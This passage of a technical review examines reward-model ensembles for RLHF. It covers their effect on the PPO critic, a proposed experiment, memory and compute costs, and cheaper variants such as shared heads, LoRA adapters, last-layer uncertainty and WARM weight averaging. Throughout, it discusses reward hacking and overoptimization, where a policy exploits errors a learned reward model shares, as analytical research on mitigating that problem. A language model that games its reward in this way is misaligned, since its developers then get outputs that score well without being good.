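The word "stable" can also mislead, since in the title of *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) it mainly means less reward hacking. Miao, Ding and colleagues penalize responses whose internal representations in the reward model lie far from those of the starting policy's responses, and they show that this penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective. This is a reason to expect less overoptimization, but not necessarily a steadier critic.

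The closest test of an averaged reward also had little to do with the critic. Fu and colleagues averaged the weights of five reward models into a single model, a method called WARM. Averaging does not make the reward pessimistic. After one epoch of PPO with WARM, the policy won 60.7% of length-adjusted comparisons with its starting model, while ordinary PPO won 0.1%. WARM's win rate declined in a second epoch. Their plot of critic losses compares only the bounded reward with raw scores, so we can't tell whether WARM made the critic steadier.

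One study did measure how much the outcome varies between training runs. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with a variance-aware version for each pairing of a language model and a reward source. One pairing used GPT-2 and an ensemble of ten reward models. The variance-aware version trains on the ensemble's mean score but multiplies each response's KL penalty by the variance of its scores. Its policies differed less in their true rewards, as scored by a separate reward model.

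This is a useful measure of reliability, but it doesn't isolate the critic. A stronger KL penalty could produce the same result, because policies that stay close to the same starting point also stay close to one another. Multiplying the penalty by the variance makes it stronger whenever the variance is above 1. Ruling this out would require giving the ordinary PPO runs a KL penalty that was just as strong on average.

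### An experiment that could settle the question

As a first test, researchers could run PPO with a single reward model until training collapses, saving the responses and the critic's predictions at several stages. They could then load the other reward models one at a time to score the saved responses, which would avoid the memory problem that stopped Lin and colleagues.

Those scores would show whether the responses with the largest critic errors are also the ones the reward models disagree about. The researchers could also train a new critic for each way of combining the scores, using the same responses each time, and compare the critics' explained variance on held-out responses. Because only the reward would differ between critics, any consistent difference in explained variance would come from it. This would test whether a pessimistic score is easier to predict, but not whether a more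 predictable score would have kept the policy from failing.

That requires full PPO runs with five kinds of reward:

- a single reward model, using a different member of the ensemble in different runs
- a single reward model with its scores rescaled to match the spread of the ensemble's lowest score
- the mean score
- the lowest score
- the mean minus a variance penalty

The rescaled scores would show whether pessimism does anything that a smaller reward scale would not. Each of the five kinds of reward should be tested with λ at 0.95 and 1, and with KL coefficients of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, for a total of 30 combinations. Ten seeds per combination would give 300 runs, 60 for each kind of reward. If the true collapse rate fell from 50% to 25% between two kinds of reward, comparing their runs would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Small models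 would make this much training feasible, as the 160 GPT-2 policies of Banerjee and colleagues show.

It would be fairer to start each critic from the same fine-tuned language model and then pretrain it on the reward used in its run than to start every critic as a copy of one reward model. A copy's predictions would match the rewards in the single-model runs better than those in the ensemble runs. The other steadying measures that Zheng and colleagues combined, such as clipping the critic's loss, should be the same in every run. Reward normalization should be off, because it would remove some of the differences in scale that the experiment is meant to test.

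Raw critic loss is not comparable between rewards with different scales, so explained variance should be the main measure. *Le Critique* (2026) computes it for each batch, averages it over the last 50 batches, and reports how much it varies between seeds. At λ = 1, the paper also measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the advantages. However, an average over the last batches would be misleading after a collapse, so this experiment would need the values from the batches leading up to the collapse.

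Explained variance also depends on the policy, so at a few checkpoints the researchers should also compare some of the critic's predictions with the average reward over many completions of the same partial response, as Li and colleagues did.

They would also have to define collapse before the runs begin, using the same measure of response quality for all five rewards. The definition could require that quality fall below the starting model's level and stay there for 200 updates, and that the training reward drop suddenly. Without the condition on training reward, ordinary overoptimization would count as collapse.

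If training collapsed less often with the ensemble's lowest score than with the rescaled single model, that would be evidence for pessimism. If the mean did equally well, combining several models would be enough and pessimism would be unnecessary. A benefit only at λ = 0.95 would suggest that the ensemble helped by reducing the bias from the critic's later predictions. If collapses became rarer but the critic's predictions were no more accurate, the ensemble would have protected the policy without steadying the critic.

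## What an ensemble costs, and the cheaper versions

To use a reward ensemble, developers have to train extra reward models, hold them in memory during PPO, and score every response with each of them. Lin and colleagues gave up on the idea because of its memory use, but four extra reward models take only about half as much memory as a critic of the same size.

### Memory

Suppose every model in a PPO run has seven billion parameters. A frozen model stores only its weights, at 2 bytes per parameter in the usual 16-bit format. A model in training typically needs 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weights, 2 for the gradients, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages that the Adam optimizer keeps.

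| Model | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total for ordinary PPO | | 252 GB |
| Four more reward models | 2 | 56 GB |
| Total with an ensemble of five | | 308 GB |

The ensemble adds 22% to the memory total in the table. The real percentage is smaller because the table leaves out the intermediate results that training stores and the cache that a model keeps of earlier tokens while it generates. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 features per token, this cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, so generating 64 responses of 1,000 tokens at once takes about 34 GB, which is more than two of the reward models take together.

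A measurement by Liu and colleagues offers a rough check. Peak memory fell by 20% when they replaced a full-sized critic with smaller ones. Removing the critic entirely would cut the 252 GB by 44%, but one would expect a smaller measured saving if the small critics and the uncounted items take up a good part of the peak.

An extra 22% could still be too much in 2023, because each GPU has its own memory limit. With eight 80 GB GPUs, a simple set-up divides the training state of the policy and the critic among them but puts a full copy of every frozen model on each. The table compares this with two other arrangements, in GB per training GPU.

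| Arrangement | One reward model | Five reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen models copied to every GPU | 56 | 112 |
| All models divided among the GPUs | 32 | 39 |
| Reward models on separate GPUs | 30 | 30 |

The ensemble doesn't fit with copying, even though the eight GPUs have 640 GB in total and the models need only 308 GB. Dividing every model among the GPUs (sharding) solves this but adds communication, since the GPUs must fetch pieces of each model from one another. The reward models could instead run on a separate server that receives finished responses and sends back scores. The five reward models take 70 GB, so they would just fit on one more 80 GB GPU.

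Another option is offloading, which keeps the reward models in CPU memory and loads them onto the GPU one at a time. This works because PPO needs them only once per batch, after the policy has generated its responses. At 25 GB per second, loading a 14 GB model takes about 0.6 seconds.

ZeRO, a widely used sharding method, dates from 2020, so Lin and colleagues were probably limited by hardware and engineering time, especially since the model in their PPO runs had only three billion parameters.

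The relative increase in memory from an ensemble also depends on how developers train the policy. *Efficient RLHF* ran PPO only with LoRA because of the "extreme cost" of full fine-tuning. LoRA trains so few weights that the policy and critic each need little more than 14 GB. The four models then take about 56 GB, and four more reward models would double that. An ensemble is therefore a modest addition to full fine-tuning but a large one for developers who lack the resources for it.

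Reward models can be much smaller than the policy. Five of the 44-million-parameter models that Coste and colleagues used would take less than half a gigabyte. Zhang and colleagues object that larger reward models generally work better. If so, the memory used for an ensemble could instead go to a single, larger reward model.

### Scoring and training

One unit here is the computation needed to run a seven-billion-parameter model over one response. Training the model on a response takes about three units, because computing the gradients takes roughly twice as much work as computing the output.

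For each response, PPO uses one unit of compute for generation and one each for the reference model, the reward model and the critic's predictions. Two training passes over the policy and the critic, as in the runs of Lin and colleagues, add 12 units, for a total of 16. Four more reward models add 4 units, or 25%. With a single training pass the total is 10, so the same four models add 40%.

The increase in running time should be smaller, because the policy generates one token at a time, which is slow for the amount of computation involved, while a reward model processes the whole response at once. If generation takes half the time of each step and the other 15 units of computation take the rest, four extra units lengthen the step by about 13%.

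Timings from Chen and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much time extra reward-model scores add. Their method added 9.5 seconds to an 11.7-second step, mostly by scoring each sentence up to three more times. If a response had ten sentences, each extra score took about 0.3 seconds, and four extra scores per response would lengthen the step by about 11%. But their reward model was less than a quarter of the policy's size, so full-sized models would probably add more time.

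Training the members can take more computation than using them. Zheng and colleagues used 160,000 comparisons for their English reward model. One pass over that many comparisons covers 320,000 responses and takes 960,000 units of computation. A PPO run of 1,000 batches with 512 responses each takes about 8.2 million units. If the responses are equally long in both cases, training four extra reward models takes 47% as much computation as the whole PPO run, and nearly twice as much as the extra scoring.

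However, developers train the reward models only once and can reuse them. Spread over 20 PPO runs, this training adds about 2% to the compute for each run. Developers can also train the members one after another on the same GPUs. Separately pretrained members, which gave Eisenstein and colleagues their best ensembles, would take much more compute, because pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning on comparisons.

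### What the cheaper versions save

The lower-memory versions share most of one reward model's weights among the members, or replace the members with a single model. The table gives approximate figures for seven-billion-parameter reward models with 4,096 features in the last layer. "Extra memory" means memory beyond what a single reward model uses.

| Version | Extra memory | Full passes per response | Measure of uncertainty |
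|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate models | 56 GB | 5 | Disagreement between whole models |
| Five LoRA adapters | 0.3 GB | 5 | Disagreement between similar models |
| Five heads | Under 0.1 MB | 1 | Disagreement in the last layer |
| Last-layer formula | 0.07 GB | 1 | Distance from the training responses |
| Averaged weights | None | 1 | None |
| Predicted distribution | Almost none | 1 | The model's own estimated spread |

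The adapter figure assumes a rank of 32 on the four attention matrices in each of 32 layers, which comes to about 34 million parameters per ensemble member.

### Several heads on one network

Suppose a reward model has M parameters in its main network (the backbone) and L in its final scoring layer (the head). An ensemble of k separate reward models has k(M + L) parameters, while k heads on a shared backbone have M + kL. If the backbone outputs 4,096 features, L is only about 4,096. The shared backbone also needs only one pass to produce all k scores.

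*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three heads, using the lowest of their scores. The policy and reward model had 1.3 billion parameters each, and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human judges. PPO ran for 15 epochs with three random seeds. Under a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three-headed model prevented most of this decline and reached a similar gold score to three separate reward models. It also needed one epoch of reward training, while the separate models had three.

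They chose three members because earlier work had found no gain from four or five. But Coste and colleagues found ensembles of three noticeably worse than ensembles of four, so a larger ensemble of separate models might have beaten the shared one.

The heads can disagree only about how to weigh the backbone's features. If wᵢ holds the weights of head i and F(x) is the backbone's output for response x, the gap between two heads' scores is

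(wᵢ − wⱼ)·F(x)

If the backbone gives an exploit the same features as a good response, each head assigns both the same score. The heads also tend to become alike. With the backbone fixed, the loss on the comparisons has no separate minima where different heads could settle, so differences in their starting weights remain mainly in directions that the comparisons don't constrain. The remaining disagreement between heads can flag an unfamiliar response, but it doesn't reveal mistakes in the features.

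Ahmed and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which separate heads on one backbone made the reward model's confidence more accurate overall, but the heads' uncertainty was only weakly related to the model's errors. Ahmed and colleagues think the two studies' results may differ because the earlier one used summaries and theirs used open-ended instructions.

The choice of combining rule matters more here than with separate models. The average of several linear heads is

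(1/k) Σ wᵢ·F(x) = w̄·F(x)

where w̄ is the average of the heads' weights. This is an ordinary reward model with one head. A multi-headed model therefore offers something new during PPO only if the developers take the lowest score or penalize disagreement.

### Adapters

LoRA lets each member alter the backbone a little. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and columns, member n uses

Wₙ = W₀ + BₙAₙ

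where Bₙ has d rows and r columns, Aₙ has r rows and d columns, and r is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 32, the two added matrices have 262,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. All members share W₀, so memory barely grows. Scoring costs as much as before, because each adapter changes the network's internal results and every member needs its own pass.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* compared three-member ensembles built from adapters, heads or separate models, using a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. Adapters alone performed poorly because the backbone had not been trained to predict rewards. The researchers therefore trained the whole backbone with several heads on one set of comparisons, then trained the adapters and heads on another.

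In best-of-n sampling with n up to 200, the adapters did as well as the separate models, and both beat a single reward model. The PPO comparison left out the separate models, and the adapters did best among the remaining methods. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, the average score was 4.35 with adapters and 4.20 with heads. The margins of error were 0.12 and 0.10, so this is weak evidence that adapters are better. Using the mean score also put the heads at a disadvantage, because averaging several heads is equivalent to using one. In a side comparison, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean did about as well as using the mean alone.

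Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* that disagreement between ordinary adapters was a poor measure of uncertainty. They suspected the adapters were too alike, since each learns only a small change to the same network.

To fix this, they reward differences between the adapters during training. They stack the adapters' matrices A₁, A₂ and so on into one tall matrix. If all the adapters are the same, the rank of this matrix (the number of independent rows) is no higher than that of a single adapter's matrix. Maximizing rank directly is impractical, so they instead maximize the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values) divided by the Frobenius norm (a measure of the overall size of its entries).

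For two members with r = 1 and d = 2, the stacked matrix has two rows. The ratio is 1 if both rows are (1, 0) and √2, or about 1.41, if they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so training favours the second pair.

This term makes the adapters' weights different, but their scores need not differ in useful places. The comparison loss applies to the members' average score, so if one member scores a response 5 points too high and another 5 points too low, the average is unchanged and the loss doesn't correct either. Some of the disagreement may therefore have little to do with how uncertain the reward is.

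During PPO, Zhai and colleagues subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean score, after centring it on the average seen so far. They keep a KL penalty but argue that it can fail on poor responses. If the policy gives a response half the probability the starting model gave it, the logarithm in the KL penalty is −0.69, so the penalty becomes a bonus. They report that the uncertainty penalty was pivotal in reducing overoptimization in tests on summaries and questions to an assistant.

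### Uncertainty from the last layer

Zhang and colleagues, whose adversarial method AdvPO changes the score as the policy changes, avoid extra members altogether. They estimate how uncertain a single reward model is from the embedding e of the response in its last layer:

U = b √(e·M⁻¹e)

M is the sum of eeᵀ over all responses in the comparison data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and b sets the width of the confidence region. The estimate U is low for responses that resemble the training data. Suppose 100 training responses have the embedding (1, 0), one has (0, 1), and the multiple of the identity matrix is 1. Then M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. With b = 1, U is 0.10 for a new response with embedding (1, 0) and 0.71 for one with embedding (0, 1).

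M can be inverted before PPO starts. Using the inverse then takes about d² multiplications per response, or 17 million for d = 4,096, compared with roughly seven billion for every token the reward model processes.

To test the estimate, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model and saved responses every ten steps of PPO. The estimated uncertainty rose as the gap between the learned reward and the gold reward widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap less closely, particularly on summaries, and using five such models did not fix the problem.

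They then trained policies on real human comparisons and judged the responses with a combination of GPT-4 and human labelling. The table shows how often AdvPO won, tied and lost, in percent.

| Opponent | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| PPO with three 3B reward models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
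| PPO with five LoRA adapters | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

Much of AdvPO's gain on summaries came from the reference responses it uses as a standard of comparison. AdvPO led PPO by 57 points, but by only 16 when PPO had the references too.

The comparison with the three smaller models roughly matches the memory budgets, so it tests whether developers should use one large reward model or several small ones, and the result favours the large one. It doesn't show that the last-layer estimate is better than the disagreement between three full-sized models, because the smaller models were also less accurate as reward models. The result for adapters depends on the researchers' own version of a competing method, although they tried two versions and reported the better one on each dataset.

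The last-layer estimate takes the embedding as given. The supporting theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, and the argument for pretrained models is that their features are general enough for most of the error to lie in the final weights. If the features are misleading, the estimated uncertainty U can be low even for a response that the reward model scores inaccurately.

M also differs from the matrix in Zhu and colleagues' theory, which is built from the differences between the two responses in each pair. A feature that both responses always share therefore stays uncertain under their matrix but counts as thoroughly covered under M.

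### Averaging the weights

WARM (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), the weight-averaging method that Fu and colleagues tested, starts all members from the same pretrained model, because averaging the weights of unrelated networks generally produces a useless one. After the members were fine-tuned, the averaged model was at least as accurate as they were on average.

The members differ in training data order, learning rate, dropout and starting checkpoint. Developers must train every member, but PPO then loads one reward model and runs it once per response.

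To a first approximation, averaging the members' weights gives the same scores as averaging their predictions. But when Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did and was more accurate on summaries from new sources.

In a simplified two-layer reward model, each training run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs makes the feature's influence proportional to p. Averaging their network weights makes it proportional to p², because averaging weakens the feature once where the network detects it and again where the last layer uses it. If 90% of runs learn a useful feature and 10% learn a quirk, the ratio of the useful feature's influence to the quirk's is 9 to 1 with score averaging and 81 to 1 with weight averaging.

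A feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight under either method. The WARM paper acknowledges that if every member prefers long summaries, the averaged model will too. WARM therefore can't remove the shared exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

The reinforcement-learning tests used summaries and a simpler algorithm than PPO. A policy trained on the average of six reward models beat one trained on the best single model 79.4% of the time, as judged by the language model that had labelled the training comparisons. The figure therefore measures agreement with that model's preferences, not people's. Scores from a separate, larger reward model also eventually fell with WARM, although averaging ten models delayed the fall without raising the peak.

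The WARM paper compares WARM only with a two-member prediction ensemble, "for computational reasons". WARM did better even when it also had just two members, but the paper did not test a larger prediction ensemble.

They also argue that the averaged model gives smoother rewards, meaning small changes in a response change its score less, and that this should make reinforcement learning more stable. Smoother rewards would also help a critic, since similar endings would produce similar returns. But their experiments measure reward hacking, so the effect on the critic remains a conjecture.

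WARM's averaged model produces only one score, so it can't show how much the original reward models disagree. Developers could keep those models on disk and periodically use them to score a sample of responses. This would reveal growing disagreement without keeping the models loaded throughout PPO, but it would not change the reward.

### One model that predicts a distribution

A reward model can also output a mean and a standard deviation for each response, as each head in Yan and colleagues' model does. This adds one number to the model's output, and Hahami and colleagues' formula can turn the predicted distribution into a pessimistic score.

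The difficulty is in learning the right spread. Suppose two responses have normally distributed scores with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The probability that the first scores higher depends only on

(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

If two responses have mean rewards of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, the first has a 76% chance of being preferred. Means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 2 give the same chance. Comparison data alone therefore can't determine the overall size of the standard deviations, which depends on other training choices.

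A learned spread also tends to reflect how much annotators disagreed about responses similar to the training data. Pessimism in RLHF instead needs a measure of the reward model's uncertainty about responses outside that data. A single model can't reveal this uncertainty through disagreement with other models, and it may predict a small spread for an exploit that no annotator saw.

### How far cost explains the limited use

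Cost clearly held back the early research, and it motivated the work on heads, adapters and last-layer uncertainty.

There is little public evidence about what the large laboratories use. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback among its rewards, alongside code execution and known answers to mathematics problems. Google thus adopted the version that needs the fewest computing resources, which has no pessimism. The 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues mentions a method that pools the votes of several reward models to estimate preferences more reliably. If developers used such votes only to clean the comparison data, the ensemble would take up no memory during PPO.

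Memory and compute are a weaker explanation for why pessimistic ensembles haven't spread since 2024. A developer who can train a seven-billion-parameter critic can usually find room for four frozen reward models, which together need half as much memory. Developers without that room have been able to put several reward heads on one model and take the lowest score, with almost no extra memory or compute. If resources had been the only obstacle, these lighter versions would probably have spread.

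Doubts about whether ensembles help probably matter more than the extra compute they need. An ensemble doesn't correct errors that all its reward models share, and pessimistic ways of combining their scores have often done no better than taking the mean. When the mean is good enough, averaging the models' weights into a single model gives most of the same benefit.

The move to verifiable rewards also removes much of the demand for ensembles, because it leaves no learned scores to combine. Where the reward is still learned, critic-free training makes ensembles easier to fit in memory. Under the same assumptions as before, GRPO with five reward models needs 196 GB, 56 GB less than PPO with one. But switching to GRPO also removes the critic that the ensemble was meant to stabilize.
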